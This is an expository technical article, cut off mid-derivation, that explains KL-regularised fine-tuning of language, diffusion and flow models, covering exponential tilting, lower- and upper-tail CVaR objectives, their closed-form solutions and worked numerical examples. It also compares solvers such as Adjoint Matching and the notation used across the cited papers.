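# Conditional value-at-risk and exponential reward tilting as ways to fine-tune generative models

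## What do fine-tuning, reward tails and conditional value-at-risk mean?

A generative model is a program that randomly produces new text, images, molecules or other objects that resemble the examples in its training data. After this initial training, called pretraining, developers often fine-tune the model, which means they train it further so that its outputs score better on some measure of quality. They usually aim to raise the average score while keeping the model close to its original behaviour, and the exact solution to that problem is called exponential tilting. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages only the scores at one end of the range, so developers can use it to improve the worst outputs or the best ones instead of the overall average.

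### Models and rewards

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution over possible outputs. A language model's outputs are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), and running the model draws one sequence according to its probability. Many image and molecule generators are flow models, which start from random noise and move it along a learned velocity field until it becomes an image or molecule. Diffusion models turn noise into a sample through small random steps. *Flow Density Control* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can be described equivalently as flow models, so most results for one family carry over to the other. The pretrained model's distribution is the base distribution, p0. Fine-tuning replaces it with a new distribution, p.

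A reward, r, is a number that scores one output, and higher is better. In *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026) scored images with ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, and molecules by the negative of a computed energy, so that more stable molecules score higher. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) scored continuations of film reviews with a sentiment classifier. Since every output has a reward, a distribution over outputs also gives a distribution of rewards, and the "tails" are its low and high ends. An image in the lower tail has a low reward but does not necessarily look strange.

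### The price of leaving the base model

If a developer maximised average reward and nothing else, the ideal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output and produce it every time. The standard remedy is to charge for every departure from the base distribution. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ p0) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / p0(x) )

The sum runs over all outputs x (for images it becomes an integral) and the logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero when p equals p0 and positive otherwise. Expected-reward fine-tuning then maximises

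average of r under p − λ · KL(p ‖ p0)

where the weight λ sets the price. The same kind of penalty appears in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where training starts from a copy of the pretrained language model and the penalty keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original.

A case with two outcomes shows the trade. Suppose that the base model gives a good answer (reward 1) half the time and a bad answer (reward 0) the other half. Fine-tuning can raise the probability of the good answer, at these prices:

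| Probability of the good answer | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective, λ = 0.5 | Objective, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.193 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.65 | −0.39 |

The first small step away from the base model adds almost no penalty, and each further step adds more. With λ = 0.5, the best probability of giving the good answer is about 0.88. With λ = 2, it is about 0.62, and a model that always gives the good answer does worse than the unchanged base model. If p gives any probability to an output that p0 never produces, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite and so is the penalty. Fine-tuning under a KL penalty can therefore only reweight outputs that the base model could already produce, however rarely.

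The divergence is an average under p, so the penalty can be divided among individual outputs. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define the regularised reward of an output as r(x) − λ · log( p(x) / p0(x) ), whose average is exactly the objective above. The regularised reward can rank outputs differently from the plain reward. In the example with λ = 0.5, once the good answer has probability 0.9, its regularised reward is 0.71 and the bad answer's is 0.80, because the logarithm is negative for an output that has become rarer. Subtracting the penalty from each output's reward or from the average reward gives the same overall average, but the choice matters for tails. Liu and colleagues average the worst regularised rewards, whereas Wang and colleagues average the plain rewards in the tail and subtract the KL penalty separately.

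Chaudhary and colleagues adjust λ during training by at most two per cent at each update, raising it when the divergence is above a chosen target and lowering it when the divergence is below. De Santi and colleagues also allow penalties based on measures of distance other than KL, noting that KL can cause a model to miss rare but valuable kinds of output. The KL version is still the one for which simple exact solutions exist.

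### Quantiles and tail averages

Suppose a model produces ten outputs with equal probability, and their rewards are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The average reward is 5.5. For a tail fraction q of 0.2, the lower-tail CVaR is the average reward of the worst fifth of the outputs (1 and 2), which is 1.5. The upper-tail CVaR is the average reward of the best fifth (9 and 10), which is 9.5.

The formal definition goes through quantiles. The quantile of the reward at level u, for u between 0 and 1, is the smallest value such that at least a share u of the outputs score that value or less. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the finance term for the same thing. When rewards vary continuously, so that no single value has a positive probability of its own, the two tail averages are:

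- lower-tail CVaR = average of r, given that r is at or below its quantile at level q
- upper-tail CVaR = average of r, given that r is at or above its quantile at level 1 − q

The quantile t is the threshold where the tail begins. When q = 1, the tail is the whole distribution, so both quantities equal the ordinary average. As q shrinks towards zero, they approach the lowest and highest possible rewards, respectively.

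When rewards are discrete, as in the example, averaging everything at or above the quantile can include too many outputs. The quantile at level 0.8 is 8, and the average of everything at or above 8 is 9, but that average covers three tenths of the outputs instead of the best fifth. The general definition counts an output on the boundary only in part. Uryasev's lecture slides, *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)*, give an example with six equally likely losses. To average the worst five twelfths, the two largest losses get a weight of two fifths each and the third largest gets one fifth. By the same rule, the best quarter of the ten outputs consists of 10, 9 and half of 8, with an average of 9.2.

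Conditional value-at-risk averages the tail because the threshold alone, though simpler, does not reflect how low the rewards below it are. If the reward of the worst output fell from 1 to −100, the quantile at level 0.2 would still be 2, but the lower-tail average would drop from 1.5 to −49.

### What the average leaves out

Compare the ten-output model with a second invented model whose outputs score 5 half the time and 6 the other half.

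| | Average | Worst fifth | Best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model (5 or 6) | 5.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Spread-out model (1 to 10) | 5.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 |

If both models have the same KL divergence from the base model, expected-reward fine-tuning does not favour either. The steady model is clearly better for a medical chatbot, while the spread-out one is clearly better for a chemist who will synthesise only the most promising candidates.

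An obvious fix is to account for the spread of the rewards, for example by subtracting their variance, which De Santi and colleagues include in their list of risk-averse objectives. But variance counts deviations above and below the average alike. A model that scores 6 on 90% of its outputs and 1 on the rest has an average of 5.5 and a variance of 2.25, and so does a model that scores 5 on 90% of its outputs and 10 on the rest. Only a measure that covers one tail at a time can distinguish the first model's occasional low scores from the second's occasional high ones.

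The two tails correspond to two practical purposes. One is to have fewer bad outputs. Chaudhary and colleagues object to safety training that limits only a language model's expected harmfulness, because good outputs can then offset bad ones. Liu and colleagues make the same point and add that even a small probability of severe harm may be unacceptable in settings such as medical advice, legal assistance and disaster management. For language models, one also has to specify what the worst fraction is a fraction of. Liu and colleagues take the worst responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues define the tail over whole episodes, including the prompt, so a few hostile prompts could account for most of the tail.

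The other purpose is to find exceptional outputs. In *Deep symbolic regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to propose mathematical formulas that fit a set of data. Only the best formula found matters in such a search. They called the mismatch between training on an average and judging by the best few samples the "expectation problem", and trained instead on the top-scoring fraction of each batch. Wang and colleagues make a similar case for molecular design, and accept that improving the upper tail may lower the average reward.

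A third purpose of CVaR in fine-tuning is to make a model reproduce the extremes found in real data. *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Gamage, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way for models of river flow and stock returns. The penalty is the squared gap between the CVaR of the generated samples and that of the data, so it discourages too many extreme samples as well as too few.

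### From portfolio losses to rewards

CVaR optimisation began with investment portfolios. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, published in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) proposed choosing a portfolio to minimise the average of its largest losses. Value-at-risk was already very popular, but it can rate two portfolios together as riskier than the sum of their separate risks, and it is hard to minimise because an optimiser can get stuck in one of several local minima. CVaR avoids the first problem. Their main contribution was to get around the second by expressing CVaR as the minimum of a simple function of the threshold, so that one calculation yields the portfolio, its CVaR and its value-at-risk. They also list other names for CVaR, including mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR.

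The earlier methods worked for problems like choosing a portfolio, where the investor's choice does not usually change the prices of the assets. They did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error and its own choices determine which outcomes occur. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) presents a method for this case, which was used to train a risk-sensitive player of the computer game Tetris. Fine-tuning a generative model is like reinforcement learning in this respect, because it changes the distribution of outputs.

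*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses a maze to show how the two criteria can favor different routes. A program gains 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step. The short route crosses a zone where, one time in five, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short route still has the higher average return, but the long route has the higher lower-tail CVaR because it avoids the guard's zone.

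The sign reverses between finance and machine learning because investors measure losses, and a reward is the opposite of a loss. The worst outcomes are the largest losses or the smallest rewards, so the aim is to minimise their average in finance and maximise it in machine learning. If the ten rewards above were returns on an investment, the losses would run from −10 to −1. The worst fifth would average −1.5, and minimising that figure is the same as maximising the lower-tail average of 1.5. "CVaR" without further description therefore nearly always refers to the worst outcomes, whether they are the large numbers or the small ones.

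Wang and colleagues call CVaR at the good end "right-CVaR", and De Santi and colleagues call it "superquantile". "Superquantile" can mislead, since Rockafellar and Royset, in *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures*, use it for CVaR in general, as the counterpart of "quantile" for value-at-risk.

### Symbols in the main papers

The papers share most of their ideas but use mostly different notation. A dash means that a paper's basic objective doesn't include that quantity.

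| Work | Tail | Tail fraction q | Threshold t | KL weight λ | Base distribution p0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | largest losses | 1 − β | α | – | – |
| Tamar and colleagues | lowest payoffs | α | ν_α | – | – |
| Greenberg and colleagues | lowest returns | α | q_α | – | – |
| Petersen and colleagues | highest rewards | ε | R_ε | – | – |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | lowest returns | α | q_α | β | π_ref |
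| Liu and colleagues | lowest regularised rewards | α | η | β | π_ref |
| De Santi and colleagues | either | β (lower), 1 − β (upper) | q_β | α | p^pre |
| Wang and colleagues | either | β (lower), 1 − β (upper) | t | α | p^pre |
| Gamage and colleagues | most extreme samples | 1 − α | y | – | P^pre |

The most confusing difference in notation is that α and β swap meanings between the language-model papers and the flow-model papers. A number such as 0.8 can also be either a fraction or a level. Wang and colleagues, for example, set β to 0.8 for the best fifth and to 0.2 for the worst fifth, but q is 0.2 in both cases. Their p_0 is the random noise that a flow model starts from, not the base distribution. Gamage and colleagues use λ for the weight on the CVaR term.

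## What does exponential tilting do to a model's outputs?

Exponential tilting, the exact solution to expected-reward fine-tuning, multiplies each output's base probability by exp(r/λ) and then rescales the results to sum to one. High-reward outputs become more common and low-reward ones rarer, but the effect on the overall distribution of rewards depends on that distribution's original shape.

### Why the best distribution has this form

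Let Z be the average of exp(r/λ) under the base distribution. The tilted distribution is

p*(x) = p0(x) · exp( r(x)/λ ) / Z

Solving this for the reward gives

r(x) = λ · log( p*(x) / p0(x) ) + λ · log Z

Now take any candidate distribution p and put this expression into its objective. The terms containing p0 cancel, which leaves

average of r under p − λ · KL(p ‖ p0) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(p ‖ p*)

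The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, and the second is zero only if p equals p*. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique optimum, and the objective's highest value is λ · log Z, known in economics as the certainty equivalent of an exponential utility. *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Denker, Padhy and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to the whole path from noise to image. The argument requires only that Z be finite, a condition that *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024) makes explicit.

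In the earlier example with one good and one bad answer, equally likely at first, λ = 0.5 gives Z = (e² + 1)/2 ≈ 4.19. The good answer gets probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, and the objective reaches 0.5 · log 4.19 ≈ 0.717. Both answers also have a regularised reward of 0.717. All outputs have equal regularised rewards under every tilted distribution, because otherwise shifting a little probability towards an output with a higher regularised reward would improve the objective.

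### Equal steps in reward, equal factors in odds

For any two outputs x and y, Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

p*(x) / p*(y) = p0(x) / p0(y) · exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / λ )

One extra point of reward anywhere on the scale therefore multiplies an output's odds against any other output by exp(1/λ). For the model with ten equally likely outputs scoring 1 to 10, this factor is 1.65 when λ = 2. The top output's share rises from 10% to about 40%, and the bottom output's falls to 0.4%.

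Only differences in reward matter, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Outputs with equal rewards keep their original proportions. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so many papers leave the KL weight at one and scale the reward instead. The tilted distribution approaches the base distribution as λ grows, and concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the base model can produce as λ shrinks towards zero. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) also describes this second limit.

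### Does tilting shift the mean?

People often say that tilting "shifts the mean" of the reward, which is exactly true when the base model's rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(r/λ) and completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of μ + σ²/λ. The KL divergence is σ²/(2λ²), so moving the mean twice as far quadruples the divergence. At the optimum, the penalty equals half the gain in average reward. A tail objective does not preserve the Gaussian shape.

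Tilting affects other reward distributions differently. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, whose density is exp(−r) for positive r, multiplying that density by exp(r/λ) gives an exponential distribution with the lower rate 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 2, every quantile doubles, so the median rises from 0.69 to 1.39 while the 99th percentile rises from 4.6 to 9.2. With λ = 1.1, the average reward rises from 1 to 11. At λ = 1, the tilt cancels the decay and Z is infinite. At this λ or below, no best distribution exists, because moving probability toward higher rewards always improves the objective. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming a bounded reward in their theorems.

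If an output either passes with reward 1 or fails with reward 0, tilting multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/λ). For λ = 0.5, that factor is 7.4. It raises a 50% success rate to 88%, but a 1% rate to only 6.9% and a 99% rate to 99.9%.

In all three cases, the average reward rises with 1/λ at a rate equal to the reward's current variance. This is because the first derivative of log Z with respect to 1/λ is the average reward under the tilted distribution, and the second is its variance. The Gaussian's variance never changes, so its mean rises at a constant rate. The exponential distribution's variance grows as the tilt gets stronger, so its mean rises at an increasing rate. A pass/fail reward has the most variance at a success rate of 50%, so its average rises more slowly as success becomes nearly certain. The table gives the rise in average reward for each case.

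| λ | Gaussian, variance 1 | Exponential, rate 1 (variance 1) | Pass/fail, 50% success (variance 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.00 | no solution | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | no solution | 0.38 |

The same calculation works for any other property of the outputs, such as the brightness of an image. As 1/λ increases, the property's average changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. Tilting therefore raises whatever correlates with the reward, including the reward model's mistakes. In *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*, Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025) proved a version of this rule for the velocity field of a flow model.

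Such side effects can be unwelcome. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) gives an example in which points on a plane form two equally common clusters, both centred on the horizontal axis but one more spread out. The reward is higher for points closer to the axis. Tilting flattens both clusters, but it also moves probability towards the tighter one, however far apart they are, because its points already score better on average. A user might want the clusters flattened but still equally common. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, λ = 1 changes the split from 50–50 to about 61–39. Similarly, a model of handwritten digits fine-tuned for brightness would produce more eights if eights were brighter on average.

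### From the formula to a fine-tuned model

One can sample the tilted distribution without training if the reward has an upper limit. Tang describes rejection sampling, which draws outputs from the base model and keeps each with a probability proportional to exp(r/λ). The average number of draws per kept output is the largest value of exp(r/λ) divided by Z. If the highest reward exceeds λ · log Z by 10λ, that is about 22,000 draws. Fine-tuning moves the extra computation into training, so that afterwards each output takes only one run of the model.

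For language models, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on people's preferences between outputs. They then use it to score the language model's responses, and adjust the language model's weights so that responses with a high score, net of the KL penalty, become more probable. The penalty is easy to compute because a language model assigns an explicit probability to every token. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF methods aim at the tilted distribution, explicitly or implicitly. The tilt applies to each prompt separately, with its own Z, so a response gains probability only if other responses to the same prompt lose it.

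Diffusion and flow models make the penalty harder to compute, since many noisy paths can lead to the same image. Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, treat the problem as one of steering. Fine-tuning adds an extra push u, the control, to each small random step of generation. The push is measured here in units of the step's noise level σ(t). By a result known as Girsanov's theorem, the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered paths is the average of half the squared push, added up over time. For a given starting distribution, the task is then to maximise

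average of [ r(final image) − (λ/2) · ∫ ‖u‖² dt ]

In Tang's formula, the best push at each moment points in the direction that most quickly increases the logarithm of the expected final exp(r/λ), where the expectation is over the ways the base model might continue. Computing that expectation directly is usually infeasible, so the methods in use train a neural network to approximate the push.

Steering from a fixed starting distribution tilts the outputs of each starting noise separately and does not make the promising noises more frequent. Suppose half of all starting noises always lead to a good image and the other half always lead to a bad one. The tilted distribution for λ = 0.5 has 88% good images, but steering under this penalty cannot turn a bad start into a good image, so the share stays at 50%. Uehara and colleagues correct this by also learning a new starting distribution, which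 requires solving a second control problem with an additional model.

### Adjoint Matching

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found a simpler correction. During fine-tuning, they add so much noise in the early steps that the final image is independent of the starting noise. All starts are then equally promising, which removes the bias. For a flow model that mixes noise and data in the proportions 1 − t and t, this "memoryless" schedule is σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t, which is infinite at the start and zero at the end. They also proved that this is the only schedule that lets users sample the fine-tuned model with any amount of noise, including none.

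Their training algorithm, Adjoint Matching, works as follows, where v0 is the pretrained velocity field and v is the one in training:

1. Set v equal to v0.
2. Generate a batch of images from random noise X in steps of length h. Each step moves X by h · (2v(X, t) − X/t) and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ(t)√h.
3. For each finished image, compute the gradient g of r/λ, which is the direction of change in the image that raises the reward fastest.
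4. Carry g backwards through the steps. Going back one step adds h · Jᵀg to it, where J is the matrix of derivatives of 2v0(X, t) − X/t with respect to X.
5. Adjust the network's weights to bring v(X, t) closer to v0(X, t) + ½σ(t)² · g at the points that the paths visited.
6. Return to step 2 with the new v.

Step 5 is ordinary regression, since the algorithm treats the paths and gradients as fixed data. The standard alternative, differentiating through the entire simulation, takes a lot of memory. Step 4 also takes less computation than it normally would, because it uses only the pretrained field. The true gradient contains further terms that depend on the current push. These average to zero at the optimum, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues leave them out, and they prove that the optimal push is still the only point to which training can converge. They call the shortened version the "lean"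 adjoint.

Adjoint Matching was used to fine-tune a text-to-image flow model with ImageReward as the reward, and human preference was measured with HPSv2, a separate model not used in training. When images were generated without added noise, fine-tuning raised the HPSv2 score from 17.9 to 24.5 but lowered diversity (the average distance between images for the same prompt) from 56.5 to 37.2. The strongest rival, DRaFT-1, which sends the reward gradient back through only the last step, had a similar HPSv2 score of 24.4 but a diversity of only 27.4. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 instead of 12,500, which corresponds to a larger λ, let Adjoint Matching keep more diversity (43.1) but lowered its HPSv2 score to 23.3.

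The experiment also shows how far a real model can be from the distribution the formula gives. Two older solvers were run with the same objective and λ for roughly the same computing time. One ended at a preference score of 19.7 and a diversity of 53.4, and the other at 21.3 and 48.4. All three solvers had the same tilted distribution as their target, so at most one of them can have reached it.

### Newer solvers

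No later solver has clearly replaced Adjoint Matching, although several use less compute or work with more kinds of reward. Its main practical limitation is that it needs the reward's gradient, which a chemistry program or a human rating may not provide. *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data* (2026) recommends using reinforcement learning in such cases to target the same tilted distribution.

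Tilt Matching, by Potaptchik and colleagues, also needs only the reward values. It raises 1/λ in small steps, generates samples from the current model, and uses their rewards to compute how the velocity field should change. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, it matched or surpassed methods that simulate noisy paths, so it is the strongest candidate to succeed Adjoint Matching. Denker and colleagues instead generate samples, keep those that best fit the tilted distribution, and retrain the model on them. Their method never differentiates through the base model, so it can handle models too large for other solvers.

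*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of these methods, including Adjoint Matching, are regressions towards the same ideal push and differ mainly in how they estimate it. Many estimates based on reward gradients have little random error but are badly biased early in generation, when the image is still mostly noise. Estimates based on reward values alone are unbiased but become very noisy towards the end. Lee and colleagues used this analysis to make training an estimated five times as efficient as with TempFlow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The estimate is not a comparison with Adjoint Matching.

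*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) reduces the computation Adjoint Matching needs by replacing its noisy paths with deterministic ones, but the method then no longer reaches exactly the tilted distribution. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models*, by Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo (2026), helps explain why Adjoint Matching performs well. They proved that the random error in its training signal is finite, while that of two rival regression methods is infinite if they weight the steps to minimise the KL divergence between paths. The proof assumes a base distribution with a single well-behaved peak, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption for a pretrained model.

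Beyler and Bach instead chose a target that deliberately differs from the tilted distribution. Image generators settle coarse features first and details later, so their method penalizes the push more heavily in the early steps. The fine-tuned model then raises the reward mostly through details and is less likely to turn one kind of image into another. In tests on Gaussian mixtures and handwritten digits, this gave a better trade-off between reward and class balance than Adjoint Matching. Beyler and Bach have not yet tested the method on large image models.

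## Which distribution maximises the upper-tail or lower-tail average?

Replacing the average reward with a tail average changes the solution less than one might expect. The best distribution is still the base distribution multiplied by an exponential. The exponent, however, contains only the part of the reward that lies beyond a threshold t*, divided by the tail fraction q. Wang and colleagues derived both solutions:

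- upper tail: p*(x) = p0(x) · exp( (r(x) − t*)+ / (λq) ) / Z
- lower tail: p*(x) = p0(x) · exp( −(t* − r(x))+ / (λq) ) / Z

In each case, Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The upper-tail and lower-tail thresholds generally differ, even for the same q.

### Turning a tail average into an ordinary average

A tail average is awkward to optimise because the tail moves. When fine-tuning makes high rewards more common, the quantile rises, and some outputs that used to belong to the best fifth drop out of it. The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev avoids this by treating the threshold as a second variable. Written for rewards, it becomes

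upper-tail CVaR = minimum over t of [ t + average of (r − t)+ / q ]

lower-tail CVaR = maximum over t of [ t − average of (t − r)+ / q ]

Raising t by a small amount h in the upper-tail formula shows why the best t is the quantile. The first term grows by h. The excess (r − t)+ shrinks by h for every output above t, so the second term falls by h times the share of outputs above t, divided by q. The total therefore falls if that share is larger than q and rises if it is smaller, so the minimum is where the share equals q. At that point, the average of (r − t)+ is q times the gap between the tail average and t, so dividing by q and adding t gives the tail average. The lower-tail formula works the same way with the signs reversed.

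For the model with ten equally likely outputs scoring 1 to 10, the upper-tail expression with q = 0.2 takes these values:

| Threshold t | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t + average of (r − t)+ / q | 12.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

The minimum, 9.5, is the average of the best fifth. Every threshold from 8 to 9 gives this minimum, and the quantile, 8, is the left end of that interval, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's theorem. The formula also needs no special rule for outputs on the boundary. With q = 0.25, its minimum is 9.2, the same value we got earlier by counting half of the output that scores 8.

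### Solving for the upper tail

Adding the KL penalty gives the full upper-tail objective:

maximum over p of { minimum over t of [ t + average of (r − t)+ / q under p ] − λ · KL(p ‖ p0) }

For a fixed t, the quantity (r(x) − t)+ / q is just a number attached to each output, so it can serve as a pseudo-reward. Maximising its average minus the KL penalty is ordinary expected-reward fine-tuning, whose solution is an exponential tilt:

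p_t(x) = p0(x) · exp( (r(x) − t)+ / (λq) ) / Z_t

Here Z_t is the average of the exponential under the base distribution. The highest value of the objective for this t is

F(t) = t + λ · log Z_t

Only one number remains to choose, and t* is the threshold that minimises F.

This argument fixes the threshold before choosing the distribution, whereas the objective does the reverse. The order of a maximum and a minimum can matter, just as whoever moves second in rock, paper, scissors can always win. Wang and colleagues justify the swap with Sion's minimax theorem, which applies because the expression is concave in p for each t and convex in t for each p, and because they assume that the distributions a model can produce form a convex and compact set. Real networks do not satisfy this assumption exactly, since there may be no single setting of the weights that reproduces an equal mixture of two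 models. However, the set of all distributions over outputs is convex, so the solution is valid as an ideal target for the network to approximate.

The minimum of F also determines how much of the new distribution lies above the threshold. Raising t reduces the exponent of every output above t at a rate of 1/(λq). The slope of F is therefore

F′(t) = 1 − (share of p_t above t) / q

It is zero when the share equals q, so a fraction q of the fine-tuned model's outputs score above t*. This makes t* a quantile of the fine-tuned model's distribution, not of the base distribution.

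Suppose the base model's rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, q = 0.2 and λ = 5. The best fifth of the base model's outputs score above 8, but t* is 8.83. Only 11.7% of the base model's outputs score above t*, and fine-tuning raises that share to 20%.

Exactly a fraction q of the outputs scores above t* when rewards vary continuously, as Wang and colleagues assume. If some individual reward values have positive probability, as with a pass/fail reward, at most a fraction q scores strictly above t* and at least a fraction q scores t* or more.

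Knowing the tail share also makes a proof without the minimax theorem possible. The upper-tail average of any candidate p is a minimum over thresholds, so it cannot exceed the value of the formula at t*. By the identity used earlier for exponential tilting, the candidate's penalised objective is then at most

F(t*) − λ · KL(p ‖ p*)

The quantile for p* is t*, so the formula gives the exact tail average of p*, and p* attains F(t*). Every other distribution falls short of F(t*) by at least λ times its divergence from p*.

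### Solving for the lower tail

The lower-tail formula already contains a maximum over t, so the whole problem is to maximise over p and t together. Two maximisations give the same result in either order, and no minimax theorem is necessary. For a fixed t, the pseudo-reward is −(t − r)+ / q, which is zero for outputs that score at least t and negative for the rest. The best distribution is again an exponential tilt, and t* maximises

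t + λ · log( average of exp( −(t − r)+ / (λq) ) under p0 )

Setting the slope to zero shows that exactly a fraction q of the new distribution scores below t*. In the uniform example, t* is 6.01, and fine-tuning cuts the share of outputs that score below it from about 60% to 20%.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's portfolio problem also has this simpler structure, but with two minimisations instead of two maximisations. Maximising the upper-tail average reward would correspond to an investor trying to make the largest losses as large as possible.

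For the lower tail, more than one threshold can give a slope of zero. The solution is the one with the highest value of the objective, and two can tie. This happens because mixing models never raises the lower-tail average above the mean of their separate values, and it never reduces the upper-tail average below that mean. For example, suppose that one model always scores 10, another always scores 0, and a user draws from each half the time. With q = 0.5, the mixture has a lower-tail average of 0 and an upper-tail average of 10, while the mean of the two models' separate tail averages is 5 in both cases.

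Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proved the lower-tail half of this statement in terms of financial losses. This result is easy to confuse with the better-known one that dividing money between two portfolios never gives a higher risk than the average of their separate risks. Dividing the money averages the two returns in every scenario, so one can offset the other, whereas a mixture gives only one of the two returns, chosen at random. De Santi and colleagues list the lower-tail average as concave in the distribution and the upper-tail average as not concave, which is the wrong way round.

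Two solutions can tie when the base model gives a good answer (reward 1) or a bad answer (reward 0) with equal probability. With q = 0.2, the lower-tail average stays at 0 until bad answers make up less than a fifth of the total, so a small shift toward good answers incurs a penalty without raising the average. The tie occurs at a λ of about 1.52. Above that value, the best distribution is the unchanged base model. Just below it, the best distribution jumps to 96% good answers.

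### Comparison with exponential tilting

In the upper-tail solution, every output at or below t* has an exponent of zero. The probabilities of these outputs all fall by the same factor, so their relative odds match the base model's, and a terrible output becomes no rarer, proportionally, than a mediocre one. Above t*, the tilt is 1/q times as steep as an ordinary one because the objective averages over only a fraction q of the outputs. Each output in the tail therefore counts 1/q times as much as it would in the overall average, while the penalty for leaving the base model stays the same.

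The lower-tail solution reverses this pattern. Outputs above t* keep their relative odds, so an output far above the threshold gains no more than one just above it. Below t*, probability falls steeply as reward decreases. The table shows how much one extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds if the output stays on the same side of the threshold.

| Objective | Below t* | Above t* |
|---|---|---|
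| Average reward (no threshold) | exp(1/λ) | exp(1/λ) |
| Upper-tail CVaR | 1 | exp(1/(λq)) |
| Lower-tail CVaR | exp(1/(λq)) | 1 |

For λ = 5 and q = 0.2, exp(1/λ) is 1.22 and exp(1/(λq)) is 2.72. In the uniform example, the upper-tail solution makes outputs below 8.83 about 9% less likely and the best output 2.9 times as likely. The lower-tail solution doubles the probability of every output above 6.01 and makes the worst output about 200 times less likely.

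As q approaches 1, both solutions turn into ordinary exponential tilting. In the upper-tail case, nearly all outputs must lie above t*, so t* falls to the lowest possible reward. The excess (r − t*)+ is then r − t* for every output, and rescaling removes the constant t*. In the lower-tail case, t* rises to the highest possible reward, and −(t* − r)+ also becomes r − t*. CVaR fine-tuning uses an exponential as ordinary tilting does, but its exponent contains only the part of the reward beyond a threshold instead of the whole reward.

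The steeper slope makes it harder for an upper-tail solution to exist when rewards have no upper limit. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, ordinary tilting needs λ above 1, but the upper-tail objective needs λq above 1, so λ must be above 5 when q = 0.2. The lower-tail exponent is never positive, so Z is at most 1 and arbitrarily high rewards don't prevent a solution from existing.

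### One rule for all three objectives

The three exponents come from one rule, which uses the first variation of the objective. The first variation g(x) is the rate at which the objective, without the KL penalty, changes as output x gains a little probability. That probability has to come from other outputs, so only differences in g matter. In *Fenchel Tilting*, Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov (2026) explain the first variation as the gain from redistribution. Moving a small amount of probability from y to x changes the objective at the rate g(x) − g(y). For the average reward, this rate is r(x) − r(y), so g is the reward itself.

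The best fifth of the uniform base model's outputs starts at a reward of 8. If a probability of 0.001 moves from outputs scoring 3 to outputs scoring 10, the best fifth gains 0.001 at a reward of 10 and, to remain a fifth, loses 0.001 at a reward of 8. The upper-tail average therefore rises by 0.001 · (10 − 8) / 0.2 = 0.01. Moving the same probability to outputs scoring 7 would leave it unchanged. The first variation of the upper-tail average is therefore (r(x) − t)+ / q, where t is the current quantile. For the lower-tail average, it is −(t − r(x))+ / q.

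De Santi and colleagues obtain the same shapes from Danskin's theorem. The quantile is the best threshold t for the current distribution, so a small change in t has no first-order effect and one can hold t fixed while differentiating. However, their formulas multiply by q where they should divide by it. With q = 0.2, this makes the pseudo-reward 25 times too small, which has the same effect as making λ 25 times larger.

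At the best distribution, no small transfer of probability can improve the penalised objective. The first variation of the penalty is λ · log( p(x)/p0(x) ) plus a constant, so g(x) − λ · log( p*(x)/p0(x) ) must be equal for all outputs. Rearranging gives

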